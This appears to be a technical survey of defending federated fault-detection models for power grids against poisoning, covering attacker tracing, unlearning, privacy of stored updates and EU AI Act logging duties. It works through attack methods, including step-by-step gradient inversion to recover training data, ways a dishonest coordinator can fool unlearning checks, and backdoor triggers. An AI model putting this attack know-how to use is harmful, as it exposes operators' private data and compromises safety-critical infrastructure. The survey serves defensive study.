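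This check verifies only that the subtraction was computed correctly, and subtraction alone is a poor recovery method. The check also requires the removed client to open its commitments, which a hostile distributor could refuse to do.

Goswami and colleagues propose a simpler check. Each client adds a faint "fingerprint" to its updates during training. After a client's contribution is removed, that client or its peers query the model with marked data and accept the removal if the fingerprint's influence is below a threshold. The researchers report that every check succeeded, but they describe no trial in which the server skipped the removal, so it is unclear how often the method would detect this. An attacker could also leave out its fingerprint, and the check would then pass whether or not the poison was gone. The researchers leave stronger cryptographic assurance against hostile participants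 to future work.

### How a dishonest coordinator can pass the checks

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides existing verification strategies into two types and presents ways for a model provider to get past both while keeping the information it claimed to have removed. A provider with full control of training can manipulate the training data, the sequence of updates and the audit logs, according to the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025). The provider can also adjust the finished model to pass a known test.

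That last trick requires knowing the test in advance. The distributors could make the coordinator publish a hash of the repaired detector before they test it on recordings they had never shared. Each member would run the tests on its own machines. Everyone would know about the ripple by then, so a coordinator could still prepare for it. Members should therefore vary its frequency and strength and keep their choices private.

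The group could also put a quickly repaired detector into service under close supervision and retrain another from scratch in the background. If the two detectors disagree on faults with the ripple, the quick repair probably failed. If they agree, that is good evidence that the repair worked but not proof, because an attacker the group never identified would have taken part in training both.

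## Whether updates can be kept for audit and stay private

Most methods for finding the attacker or repairing the model need each distributor's updates, which secure aggregation hides from the coordinator. A group that uses secure aggregation can still vote on each new model or retrain from scratch, but it has little evidence of who planted a backdoor. The distributors therefore need to know how much private information an update reveals, and whether they can store updates in a form that investigators can use without making them usable to a thief.

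### How an update reveals the recordings behind it

An update shows how the training data changed each parameter, and in some networks that is enough to calculate the data exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) studies networks in which each first-layer neuron receives every input value and activates only if the weighted sum of those values plus a constant, the bias, is positive. For each neuron, the update contains one number per input value and one for the bias. If only one recording in the batch activated the neuron, dividing each input number by the bias number gives that recording.

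Suppose a recording consists of two measurements, 3 and 5, and is the only one to activate neuron A. The update contains 0.6 and 1.0 for the neuron's inputs and 0.2 for its bias, so dividing the input values by the bias value gives 3 and 5. Neuron B responds to this recording and to a second one, with measurements 4 and 2. Its input values in the update are 1.5 and 1.1 and its bias value is 0.4, so the same division gives 3.75 and 2.75, which matches neither recording. But anyone who has the model and knows the first recording can calculate that recording's contribution to neuron B's values, here 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting this leaves 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and division now gives 4 and 2, the second recording.

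Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi repeat these steps until no neuron isolates another recording. The table shows the percentage of each batch they recovered when the server followed the protocol and only read the updates.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 | 0.7 |
| Smartphone motion sensors | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
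| MNIST digits | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A server that tampers with the model before sending it out can recover much more data. With a sample of similar data to guide the tampering, one such attack recovered complete batches of 512 sensor recordings. *ARES* (2026) describes another such attack, which works on large batches without changing the network's architecture. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that clients can detect such tampering by checking the model's parameters before training, and concludes that it is not a serious threat in practice.

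The fault detector may not meet the conditions for exact recovery. In these tests, each client took a single training step on a network with random starting weights. A distributor that takes 50 steps per round sends only their combined effect. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reconstructed images from such combined updates, so extra steps don't guarantee privacy. *NL-SME* (2025) explains that attackers usually simulate the client's training on guessed data, which takes more computation as the number of steps grows, and proposes a method that avoids the simulation.

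Other researchers doubt that reconstruction is a realistic threat. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review, found that it poses only a limited threat to practical systems. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reconstructing images "appears improbable" in modern configurations, even when an update comes from one image. That conclusion covers attacks that search for data matching an update, but not those that calculate the data exactly. The distributors can reduce the risk from both kinds of attack by using large batches, taking many steps per round and avoiding a fully connected first layer.

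### What a thief could learn about the grid

The closest evidence for power companies is *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructed electricity readings from the updates of load-forecasting models. When an update came from a single two-day example, the method recovered London smart-meter readings almost exactly from a simple fully connected network, and with an error of about 0.19 from a convolutional network designed for time series. The error scale runs from 0, a perfect copy, to 2.

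With four examples per update, the attack's lowest error on the convolutional network was 0.47 for the London meters. Its lowest error was 0.12, or roughly 12% per reading, for another set of electricity data, because it exploited daily rhythms and trends. The attack recovered mainly the overall trend from recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time. These tests also used a single training step, and the attacker had similar data to learn from.

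Load patterns like these could show when a factory runs or a building stands empty. Equipment faults may be even more exposed. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered unusual examples first, because these activate neurons that other examples rarely do, and a rare fault could do the same. Recovered faults might also reveal the network's layout, since engineers use the ratio of voltage to current to estimate how far along a line a fault lies, but none of these experiments tested this.

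A central archive gives an intruder more to steal. Capturing one round yields 20 updates, but the archive holds 4,000, each with the distributor's name and the model it started from. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that accumulate information over many rounds. The archive also includes the earliest rounds, when the model is closest to its random starting weights, and a thief can keep a copy until better attacks appear. However, a thief who only copies the archive cannot use the stronger attacks that involve tampering with the model, because the clients have already trained on it.

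### What a repair can reveal

Removing data from a model can expose the data. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, showed that a coordinator with stored updates could reconstruct removed images by comparing the model before and after the removal. The reconstruction was fairly clear when the removed client held a single image, but partial and blurred with eight images per client. Retraining from scratch leaked less than faster removal methods. When they removed one whole category of images, the comparison always identified the category.

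An expelled distributor with thousands of recordings is therefore a much harder target than the clients in these tests, but a member that withdraws one sensitive recording is more at risk. When each client had 256 images, a single removed image was still fairly clear after a fast removal method. After retraining, only one of the four images shown was clear.

The distributors need to keep the poisoned model as evidence and in case they expelled the wrong member, so they cannot prevent the comparison by deleting it. Every member will have received both versions anyway, so the group has to concentrate on protecting the individual updates.

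### Splitting each update among the members

Li and colleagues' PDLRecover uses secret sharing so that nobody stores a complete update. Suppose a distributor's update is the number 5. The distributor chooses a random slope, say 3, and gives the other members points on the line 5 + 3x: 8 to member 1, 11 to member 2, and so on. Nobody can learn anything about the 5 from one point, but anyone with two points can work out the line and therefore the 5.

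Another distributor hides −2 in the line −2 + 4x, so members 1 and 2 receive 2 and 6. Member 1 adds its two points to get 10, and member 2 gets 17. The line through these sums equals 3 at x = 0. This is the total of the updates, 5 and −2, so the members learn the total without learning either update. The group can require more members to cooperate by using curves instead of lines.

During recovery, the members leave out the expelled client's points and apply FedRecover's estimate to the rest. In tests with 200 clients, up to 60 of them malicious, recovery took about a third less time than retraining. The recovered models were 93.9% accurate on MNIST and 93.4% accurate on motion-sensor data, compared with 95.4% and 94.6% for retraining.

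The storage burden moves from the coordinator to the members. A point takes at least as much space as the update it hides, so each of the 20 distributors would store about 160 GB. Each would also send 19 points of 40 MB per round, or 760 MB, instead of one 40 MB update.

The mathematics also needs checking, because the method may not produce the estimate FedRecover would have made. Each member runs L-BFGS on its own points, and the group then combines the results. L-BFGS multiplies updates together as well as adding them, and multiplying before combining can change the answer. For example, 1² + 3² is 10, but (1 + 3)² is 16. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the results combine into some estimate.

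PDLRecover does not help trace culprits, because the group must already know who they are. It works only with a weighted average, and if enough members collude, they can rebuild anyone's update. The description says that the final rounds drop secret sharing, but the published algorithm keeps it. Totals can also reveal an individual update. Subtracting the total for the 19 remaining distributors from the total for all 20 gives the expelled distributor's update in the first round, when the original run and the rerun start from the same model, provided the others train on the same recordings again.

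### Adding noise before storage

With differential privacy, clients add random noise that limits what anyone can infer about a single record. Jiang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Federated Unlearning with Adaptive Differential Privacy Preservation*, apply this to stored updates in a method called FedADP. Each client shortens its update to a maximum length S and adds noise to every parameter before sending it. The standard deviation of the noise is

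σ = S √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Here ε limits how much the update may reveal (a smaller ε is stricter), and δ is the small probability of exceeding that limit. If S is 1, ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001, σ is about 4.8. Across 10 million parameters, the noise is then at least 15,000 times as long as the update. Averaging cancels part of the noise, but most of it remains with only 20 distributors.

The noise also hides the attacker. *Enhancing Trust and Privacy in Distributed Networks* (2024) describes the purpose of the noise as obscuring individual contributions, which a tracing tool has to measure. By Behfar and Mortier's formula, doubling the noise quadruples the number of observations needed. The distributor that began poisoning in round 60, with a bias half as large as the ordinary noise, would then be identifiable after round 185 at the earliest, instead of round 91.

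Weaker noise preserves more evidence but may not protect the data. In Meijer and colleagues' tests, noise raised the error of their own attack on past readings from almost zero to 0.59, but an older attack trained on noisy updates still had an error of only 0.22. Protecting the data can also reduce the model's accuracy, which fell from 84.1% to 76.4% when Zhou and Zhu added enough noise to hide most features of removed images. FedADP's noise never increases during training, so the latest updates have the least protection.

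### Locking the archive until an incident

The distributors could instead encrypt and store the exact updates, splitting the key among five holders, such as member companies, an auditor and a regulator. Any three holders could open the archive together. Encryption would add little to the 160 GB of storage.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (2025) offers a useful component, a scheme in which several servers each carry out part of a decryption and prove that they did it correctly, so a dishonest key holder could not spoil the result unnoticed. It decrypts combined updates during training, so the distributors would have to adapt it to open individual records later.

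If the group also uses secure aggregation, an attacker could file an honest update in the archive and add a poisoned one to the total, so each client would have to prove that its archived update matches the one it added. Any three key holders could collude to read the archive at any time. Even a legitimate investigation would expose honest distributors, because FLForensics compares all clients.

The group might be able to trace an attacker without opening any update. An FLForensics score multiplies an update's entries by known numbers and adds the results, so if the update is split into pieces that add up to it, each piece's holder can calculate part of the score. In the earlier example, the attacker's update was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and its attack score was 8.6. If one holder has (0.5, 0.1, 2) and another has (0.1, 0.7, −2), their partial scores are 1.5 and 7.1, which add up to 8.6. The group would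 learn two scores per distributor instead of 10 million parameters per round. However, Jia and colleagues also scaled each update to length 1, which is harder to do with pieces, so this version would need its own tests.

*VeilFL* (2026) delays revealing clients' names instead of their updates. Registered clients take part anonymously, and a public log links each client's confirmed faults without identifying the client. A separate committee can look up the name only after a set number of linked faults. This protects the anonymity of a distributor that accidentally sends a single oversized update. But a backdoor built from updates of normal size might never produce a confirmed fault, in which case the committee could not identify the client that sent them.

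### Recording groups instead of members

The coordinator could store the updates as totals for small groups. If it divided the 20 distributors into five groups of four, investigators could trace a backdoor to one group but not to a specific member. The three honest members would also be under suspicion, and if the whole group were expelled, the model could no longer train on their recordings.

Combining updates makes it harder to reconstruct the training data. When clients each take one training step from the same model, their combined update is equivalent to one from a single larger batch. For example, four distributors with 64 recordings each produce the equivalent of a batch of 256. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's tests, this larger batch size reduced passive recovery of sensor data from 100% to 11.5%. Combining updates would not stop a server that tampers with the model, since the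 stronger attack they tested recovered batches of 512.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses overlapping groups to identify individual attackers. For example, the coordinator could arrange the distributors in four rows of five and collect a total for each row and each column. If only the second row and the third column look malicious, the distributor where they cross is the suspect. Two attackers in different rows and columns would leave four suspects.

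Overlapping groups can also reveal a member's individual update. If the total for distributors 1, 2 and 3 is 7 and the total for 1 and 2 is 3, distributor 3 must have sent 4. The size, number and overlap of the groups determine how precisely the coordinator can trace an attacker and how much it can learn about the other distributors. The coordinator also needs a reliable way to judge a group's total, because in a group of four, three honest updates may partly mask a malicious one.

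### Tracing and recovery inside protected hardware

With attested hardware like Google's, the distributors could upload encrypted updates that only published programs can read. A tracing program would release the names of suspects, and a recovery program the repaired model. Daly and colleagues add noise inside the hardware before releasing results, so a tracing program could work with exact updates.

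However, if the published tracing program cannot detect a new kind of attack, investigators cannot run a better one on updates that clients have already uploaded. Google's system also encrypts saved training states so that only the same program can load them. To use those states, the distributors would have to build recovery into the training program and relax the rule against returning to earlier rounds. They would also have to accept the hardware's known weaknesses. The released model could still be compared with the old one.

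### Measuring tracing and leakage together

Jia and colleagues measured how accurately FLForensics traces attackers when the coordinator has unprotected updates. Meijer and colleagues measured what updates reveal, but did not try to trace anyone. The distributors need both measurements on the same system to choose between the protections.

The group could train a fault detector on simulated recordings, have some clients plant backdoors, and give the stored records to two teams. One team would try to identify the attackers, and the other would try to reconstruct recordings, starting with the rarest faults. The group would repeat the test with different amounts of noise, group sizes and numbers of stored rounds, counting missed attackers, false accusations and recovered recordings. The second team should know which protection the records have, since the attack trained on noisy updates did far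 better than the others. If every setting that allowed accurate tracing also allowed reconstruction, the group would have to lock the exact updates away or give up tracing individual members.

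## Whether the results hold for infrastructure

Most of the evidence on recovery and tracing comes from handwritten digits and small photographs. Cao and colleagues also used purchase records and motion-sensor readings, and Jia and colleagues used tweets, but neither team used data from a power grid, a waterworks, a railway or a telephone network. A method that works on photographs may fail in a substation for several reasons.

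### How substations differ from photo collections

Experiments often use 20 to 100 clients and make a fifth or more of them malicious. There are 20 distributors with perhaps one attacker among them, and tools that look for clusters of attackers need more than one.

Researchers also tend to create differences between clients artificially, by dividing one dataset of digits unevenly so that one client gets more sevens and another more threes. The distributors' data differ in more than the mix of faults, because the same kind of fault looks different on a rural overhead line and a buried city cable. *Anomaly Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Stations Using Federated Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes evaluations of intrusion detectors for overlooking differences in equipment and data between sites.

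Faults are rare, while the ten digits in MNIST are about equally common. If one recording in a thousand contains a fault, a detector that never reports a fault is 99.9% accurate. Recordings are also correlated over time, so if researchers randomly split the recordings from one storm between training and testing, they test the model on near-copies of its training data.

An experiment ends after a fixed number of rounds, but the distributors would keep training as their networks change. Their connections are also less reliable. A storm can damage lines and cut communications at the same time, so the distributor with the most useful new recordings may be offline. Finally, errors have physical effects. A missed fault can leave a damaged line live, while a false alarm may disconnect a healthy one.

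### Attacks on energy forecasts

In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) used half-hourly readings from 20 Australian households to forecast electricity demand and solar output. They divided the households into pairs, each with one attacker, and trained for three rounds. The attackers altered their own past readings, either with random noise or with changes from a small neural network trained to make forecasts as wrong as possible.

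The trained network did more damage than random noise in most tests. At the strongest setting, it raised the honest households' error in forecasting solar output by 131%, compared with 41% for random noise. Error in forecasting demand rose less, by 46% with the trained network and 20% with random noise. Sievers and colleagues suggest that solar forecasts are easier to attack because solar output follows a similar pattern at every house, so a change that worsens one household's forecasts also worsens the others'.

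In a second attack, called a backdoor, the attackers altered only readings between 10:30 and 12:30. This raised the solar error by 48% in that window and by 25% at other times, so an operator might notice it. The demand attack was harder to notice, raising the error by 9% inside the window and 2% outside.

The researchers then tried larger groups of five households, lower weights for clients whose models performed badly on validation data, and extra training by each household on its own data. The table shows the percentage change in honest households' error compared with a shared model trained without an attack. These runs are separate from those above, so the undefended backdoor figures differ slightly.

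| Defence | Solar, all-day attack | Demand, all-day attack | Solar, backdoor window | Demand, backdoor window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +131 | +46 | +45 | +10 |
| Groups of five | +35 | +1 | +14 | −4 |
| Lower weights | +2 | +4 | +10 | +13 |
| Local retraining | −2 | −11 | 0 | −4 |
| All three | +1 | −17 | +1 | −12 |

Local retraining looks like less work than rollback, since each household only trains the poisoned model further. The "backdoor" in this case is a time of day, so every honest household has correct late-morning readings that contradict the attacker's. The distributors, however, have no honest recordings with the ripple, so local retraining might leave their backdoor intact, as further honest training did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

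The negative figures also exaggerate the recovery, because they compare a model adapted to one household with an unadapted shared model. A clean model with the same extra training might have performed better still, in which case some of the attack's damage remains.

The results for the other two defences need similar caution. Each group had one attacker, so moving from pairs to groups of five also cut the malicious share from a half to a fifth. For the weighting, Sievers and colleagues first describe a trusted validation set but later say they used each client's local validation loss, which an attacker might be able to misreport.

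### Attacks on electricity-theft detectors

In *Poisoning Attack Mitigation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning-based Energy Theft Detection*, Srewa, Winfree and colleagues study an attack closer to the one on the fault detector. They divided readings from 300 Irish smart meters equally among 30 clients representing utility companies, and simulated theft by reducing genuine readings. The malicious clients trained on a chosen set of these false readings, labelled as honest, so that the shared model would miss the same pattern of theft.

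Without a defence, accuracy fell only from 93.3% with 10% of clients malicious to 89.0% with 50% malicious, so it was a poor indicator of the attack. The attack success rate stayed fairly low until about 30% of clients were malicious, then rose sharply at 40% and above.

The results may understate the risk from one malicious distributor among 20 (5%), because these attackers did not enlarge their updates and the honest clients had their own correctly labelled examples of reduced readings. Srewa and colleagues also split the daily readings at random between training and testing, so the model had probably already seen other days from the test households.

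Their defence measures the angle between each client's update and the current shared model. The coordinator can do this while the updates are encrypted, so the distributors could screen updates without exposing them. The defence kept accuracy at 91.9% and attack success low when half the clients were poisoned.

The published rule would also remove honest clients when nobody is attacking. It flags every client whose similarity score is above the average, then repeats the test on the rest until it flags none. Suppose three honest clients score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The average is 0.4, so the coordinator removes the third. The average of the other two is 0.25, so it then removes the second. Unless the software stops earlier than described, more than one client can remain only if their scores are identical.

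In *Securing One-Class Federated Learning Classifiers Against Trojan Attacks in Smart Grid*, Bondok, Badr and colleagues go beyond filtering by correcting the model. Their fraud detectors learn normal consumption patterns without labelled examples of fraud. Attackers train on crafted low readings so that the detector accepts those readings as normal.

To remove the backdoor, honest clients generate readings that resemble the attacker's and train the model to increase its error on them, a technique called gradient ascent. They also train the model normally on genuine readings so that it still recognises honest customers.

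This method could suit the distributors once engineers have found the ripple in a missed fault, because every member could add the ripple to its own recordings. It does not need stored updates or the attacker's help, but it depends on a good imitation of the trigger.

Bondok and colleagues also propose updating the shared model from a client whose final layer is close to the median of all clients. They assume that honest clients have similar final layers. Among the distributors, that rule could repeatedly skip the company with long rural lines.

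### How FedTrident corrects a road-condition model

*FedTrident* combines detection, expulsion and correction in one system for cars that classify road surfaces from camera images. The researchers used real road photographs but divided them artificially among 100 simulated vehicles, 30 of which were malicious. The server selected 20 vehicles in each of 60 rounds. The malicious vehicles relabelled dangerous surfaces as safe ones, for example "water" as "dry".

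The server looks for the two classes whose final-layer parameters show the largest and most contradictory changes. It then splits the vehicles' updates for those classes into two groups and discards the denser group, on the assumption that attackers with the same aim send similar updates.

Each vehicle also has a rating, which starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 for every accepted update. A first rejection lowers the rating by 0.15, a second in a row by 0.30 and a third by 0.45. If the server rejects a vehicle's first three updates, the rating therefore falls to zero and the server expels the vehicle.

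The server then removes what the vehicle contributed before its expulsion:

corrected model = current model − S / M

Here S is the sum of the vehicle's accepted updates, and M is the average number of vehicles accepted in the rounds with those updates. Suppose a vehicle raised one parameter by 0.6 in a round with 15 accepted vehicles and by 0.9 in a round with 10. All accepted vehicles have equal weight, so it added 0.6/15 + 0.9/10 = 0.13 to the shared model. The formula subtracts 1.5/12.5 = 0.12, which is close. The server needs only a running total for each vehicle.

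The published pseudocode divides by the number of vehicles selected instead. In this example, it would subtract 1.5/20 = 0.075 and leave more than 40% of the contribution in place. The distributors would have to use the formula from the text.

Expelling a client early reduces the error in the subtraction, because the poison has had less time to affect honest clients' updates. Training also continues afterwards, which can repair some of the damage.

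Without a defence, the attacks cut the model's recognition rate for dangerous surfaces by an average of 43 percentage points. With the full system, the model recognised 81.1% of them, compared with 76.3% without an attack. Adding the correction step to detection and expulsion raised the recognition rate by 4.8 points and lowered the attack success rate by 2.7 points.

A repaired model that recognises dangerous roads more often than a clean one may have overcorrected. In one test, a clean model recognised 72.3% of the "water" photographs. The attacked model recognised 75.0% after detection and expulsion, and 88.0% after correction. The corrected model's overall accuracy was almost the same as the clean model's. If the six surface types were about equally common, the corrected model must have been about three points less accurate, on average, on the other five. A fault detector with the same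 bias could raise more false alarms.

*FedTrident* also introduces a safety score that gives more weight to more serious confusions:

safety score = correct answers / (correct answers + weighted errors), where the weight of an error is (e/2)^d

Here e is about 2.718, and d is the number of steps between the true and predicted classes on a scale of danger. Confusing a wet road with a dry one is an error of one step and has a weight of 1.36. Confusing ice with a dry road is an error of five steps and has a weight of 4.64. With 90 correct answers and ten errors, the score is 0.87 if all the errors confuse wet and dry roads, and 0.66 if they all confuse ice and dry roads.

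The score gives equal weight to mistaking a dry road for ice and mistaking ice for a dry road, although the first error mainly slows traffic. The distributors would need separate weights for missed faults and false alarms.

The detection step could also fail badly in their group. It always divides the updates into two clusters, even if nobody is attacking, and a lone attacker does not form a dense cluster. If the city distributors send similar updates, the server could discard theirs and keep those from the rural distributor and the attacker. The tests included runs without attackers, but the published results do not include the number of honest vehicles the server expelled.

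### When honest differences look like an attack

Federated training can damage a model even without an attacker. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to recognise abnormal behaviour in connected devices. Eight of their ten clients held data from industrial and other networks, and two held data from medical devices.

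A model trained on all the data in one place had a recall of 0.993, meaning it flagged 99.3% of the anomalies. The federated model's recall was 0.530. The loss was concentrated in the two medical clients, where recall was 0.290, compared with 0.917 for the other clients together.

Recall also changed abruptly. It was above 0.99 in the first four rounds but fell from 0.836 in round 18 to 0.373 in round 19. In *FedTrident*, the server can discard a new model if recall for the attacked class falls by more than ten percentage points in one round. An operator applying the same limit to overall recall here would have seen five such drops in 20 rounds, all without an attack.

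Most of the loss came from the alarm threshold. The model flagged a record if it scored at least 0.5. Suppose two anomalies score 0.45 and 0.40 and two normal records score 0.10 and 0.05. The model has ranked both anomalies above the normal records but flags nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch both anomalies. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking, was 0.995 for both the central and the federated model.

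Robalino-Díaz and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and recalibrated its scores, using a fitted curve to convert them into more realistic probabilities. Recall rose to 0.999, but false alarms also rose, from 14 to roughly 830 among about 7,300 normal records. On the medical data, the recalibrated model wrongly flagged more than three-quarters of the normal records.

About 95% of the records in the medical data were anomalies, whereas faults on a grid are rare. The model's inputs, as described, also include the proportion of anomalous events in each record, which nearly reveals whether it is an anomaly. The size of the drop may therefore not carry over to the distributors, but the experiment does show that differences between clients alone can cause a sudden, localised failure.

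If the fault detector suddenly started missing faults at two rural companies, putting an earlier version back into service could be a sensible precaution. In the device experiment, returning to the model from round 4 would have restored recall to 0.993. Expelling the two companies would be a mistake, because the group would lose its rural recordings and the remaining members might still cause large swings.

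Before accusing anyone, the distributors should check whether recalibration on recent, correctly labelled recordings solves the problem, and whether a member has replaced its meters or connected new equipment. A model that ranks ordinary recordings well may still contain a backdoor. If most of the missed faults contain the same ripple, recalibration is not enough and the group should investigate.

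### Live systems and incidents

Google's keyboard shows that federated learning can work in live service, but phones are very different from substations. Among the infrastructure experiments, Sievers and colleagues used household readings from 2010 to 2013, and the road-condition system has not yet been tested in a large trial with real vehicles.

None of these studies establishes whether a power, water, rail or telecoms operator relies on a federated model in service, whether anyone has poisoned such a model, or whether an operator has had to restore one. They also don't show how FedRecover, Crab, FAUN, FedUP and FLForensics would perform on these operators' data. Even a complete list of reported incidents would probably undercount attacks, because an operator that mistakes a backdoor for an ordinary missed fault won't report an attack.

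### A test on operators' own data

A better experiment would treat each real operator as one client holding all of that operator's recordings. Researchers would train on earlier recordings and test on later ones, so that no storm appeared in both sets. They would also disconnect some clients during storms, when the group most needs their data.

In some runs, one client would plant a backdoor with a trigger that never occurs in honest recordings. The attack would start early in some of these runs and late in others, and sometimes the attacker would return to honest behaviour before anyone noticed. Other runs would have no attacker but a genuine change, such as new solar farms or replacement meters, and a few would have both an attacker and a genuine change.

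The investigators would receive only the training records and engineers' reports of missed faults, which is all a real operator would have. They would have to decide whether an attack had occurred, who was responsible and how to repair the model. The researchers would then compare that repair with retraining from scratch, local retraining and simple recalibration. For each operator, they would count missed faults and false alarms separately, with and without the trigger.

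The runs without an attacker matter as much as the runs with one, and there must be enough of them to estimate the rate of false accusations. If the investigators accuse nobody in 59 independent attack-free runs, the true rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence. With only ten such runs, it could be as high as 26%.

Engineers could then try the most successful methods in real substations. The repaired detector would run alongside the existing protection equipment for a full year, to cover every season, without controlling the circuit breakers. Engineers could add the ripple to copies of incoming recordings and check whether the detector still reported the faults, without putting a line at risk.

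## What law and official guidance require operators to record

After engineers repair and test a fault detector, its owners may have to show a regulator how they trained it, what went wrong and what they changed. In the European Union, the AI Act will govern most of these records, and cybersecurity law already sets deadlines for reporting incidents. North America has binding standards for its high-voltage grid. Other technical standards and guidance from security agencies add practical detail but are not legally binding.

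### When an infrastructure model is high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its main record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems. For infrastructure, its Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. (Railways come under separate product legislation, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly.)

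In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The second test was already in the Act. The amendment clarifies the first and excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The distributors therefore could not avoid the rules by calling the detector an efficiency tool if repair crews relied on it to determine whether a line was damaged.

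The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules for companies and authorities. The accompanying web page, *Critical Infrastructure*, gives examples in which some grid models are classified as high-risk and very similar ones are not.

| Model | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
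| Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No | It only informs the operator's decision |
| Warns a control centre of an impending outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Senses pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Other safety systems work independently of it |

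The fault detector resembles the second and third examples if it only alerts an engineer and conventional protection still disconnects damaged lines, but it is much closer to the first if it operates the circuit breakers. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft also treats detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm as a safety function. A damaged line that stays live is such a situation. The Commission published the draft two months before the amendment became law, so the examples may change. The distributors should plan for the detector to be high-risk unless independent equipment would catch the faults it misses.

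A model used only for cybersecurity appears to fall outside the infrastructure category. Recital 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended solely for that purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a model that looks for intrusions in a grid's network traffic and runs independently of the grid's control systems. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The attack detector for water companies in Nijsse and colleagues' work is harder to classify, because it reads tank levels and flows. If staff also use its warnings to stop a tank from overflowing, it no longer serves cybersecurity alone.

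These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III because standards and national authorities were not ready. A detector in service before the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Article 12 and the system in service

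*Article 12* of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people recognise when the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification". It must also support monitoring by the provider after release and by operators during use.

These purposes mainly concern how the system behaves in service. For the fault detector, the log might contain each recording it examined, its output and the model version. Investigators could tell from this log that a particular version missed a fault with the ripple on 3 March, but not which distributor had trained the model to ignore the ripple.

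The division is less clear if the distributors keep training a detector that is already in service. Each new version is then an event in the system's lifetime and may be a substantial modification. That is a good reason to log when each version went into service, but not clearly a reason to log the 20 updates in each training round.

In its guide to records, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), defines a record more broadly, as a file about the system's behaviour and performance "during training or production use". The guide is not binding, however, and its worked examples (staff promotion, insulin delivery and attendance checks) all concern systems in use.

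Under the Act's rules, quoted in the same guide, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control. A provider is broadly the organisation that develops the system and releases it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. They must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, sets a different period.

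Keeping logs for six months may not be enough to investigate a backdoor. Suppose an attacker tries out the ripple in February and uses it to hide a serious fault in November. If the distributors delete logs after six months, they will have the November recording but not the records of the February trials, which might have shown where the attacker had access. They would do better to keep the logs for at least as long as a model version and its successors remain in service.

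### Where the training history belongs

Other articles of the Act come closer to requiring a training history. Article 10 covers the origin, collection and labelling of training data. Article 11 requires the technical documentation set out in Annex IV, which includes the training methods, the provenance and main characteristics of the data, dated and signed test reports, cybersecurity measures, and the changes the provider makes during the system's lifetime. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for this documentation. Article 17 requires a quality management system with procedures for managing data and keeping records.

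Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation and the quality-management documents for ten years after it puts the system on the market or into service. The minimum for event logs is six months, so it matters which category a record belongs to.

None of these provisions expressly requires the provider to keep every client's update. The distributors could probably describe the aggregation rule, the members, their recordings and the tests without storing 160 GB of updates for each training run. Keeping all the updates from four runs a year for ten years would take 6.4 TB.

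Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, provides a stronger legal argument for keeping updates. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to poison the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. The Act does not prescribe a method, so the provider could use stored updates, retrain from scratch or take some other approach. But if a group had deleted its updates and could not retrain because its members had deleted their recordings, it would struggle to show that it could resolve an attack.

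The wording of Article 15 fits some attacks on federated learning better than others. Mislabelled ripple recordings are plainly poisoned training data. A malicious update that a client crafts directly, without changing any recording, is neither training data nor obviously a pre-trained component. The article also generally requires the system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter it. An intruder in a distributor's server is an unauthorised third party, but a distributor that attacks its own group is an authorised participant. The distributors should treat all of these attacks as poisoning in their own risk assessment and not rely on the narrowest reading of the article.

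### Who is the provider when 20 companies train one model

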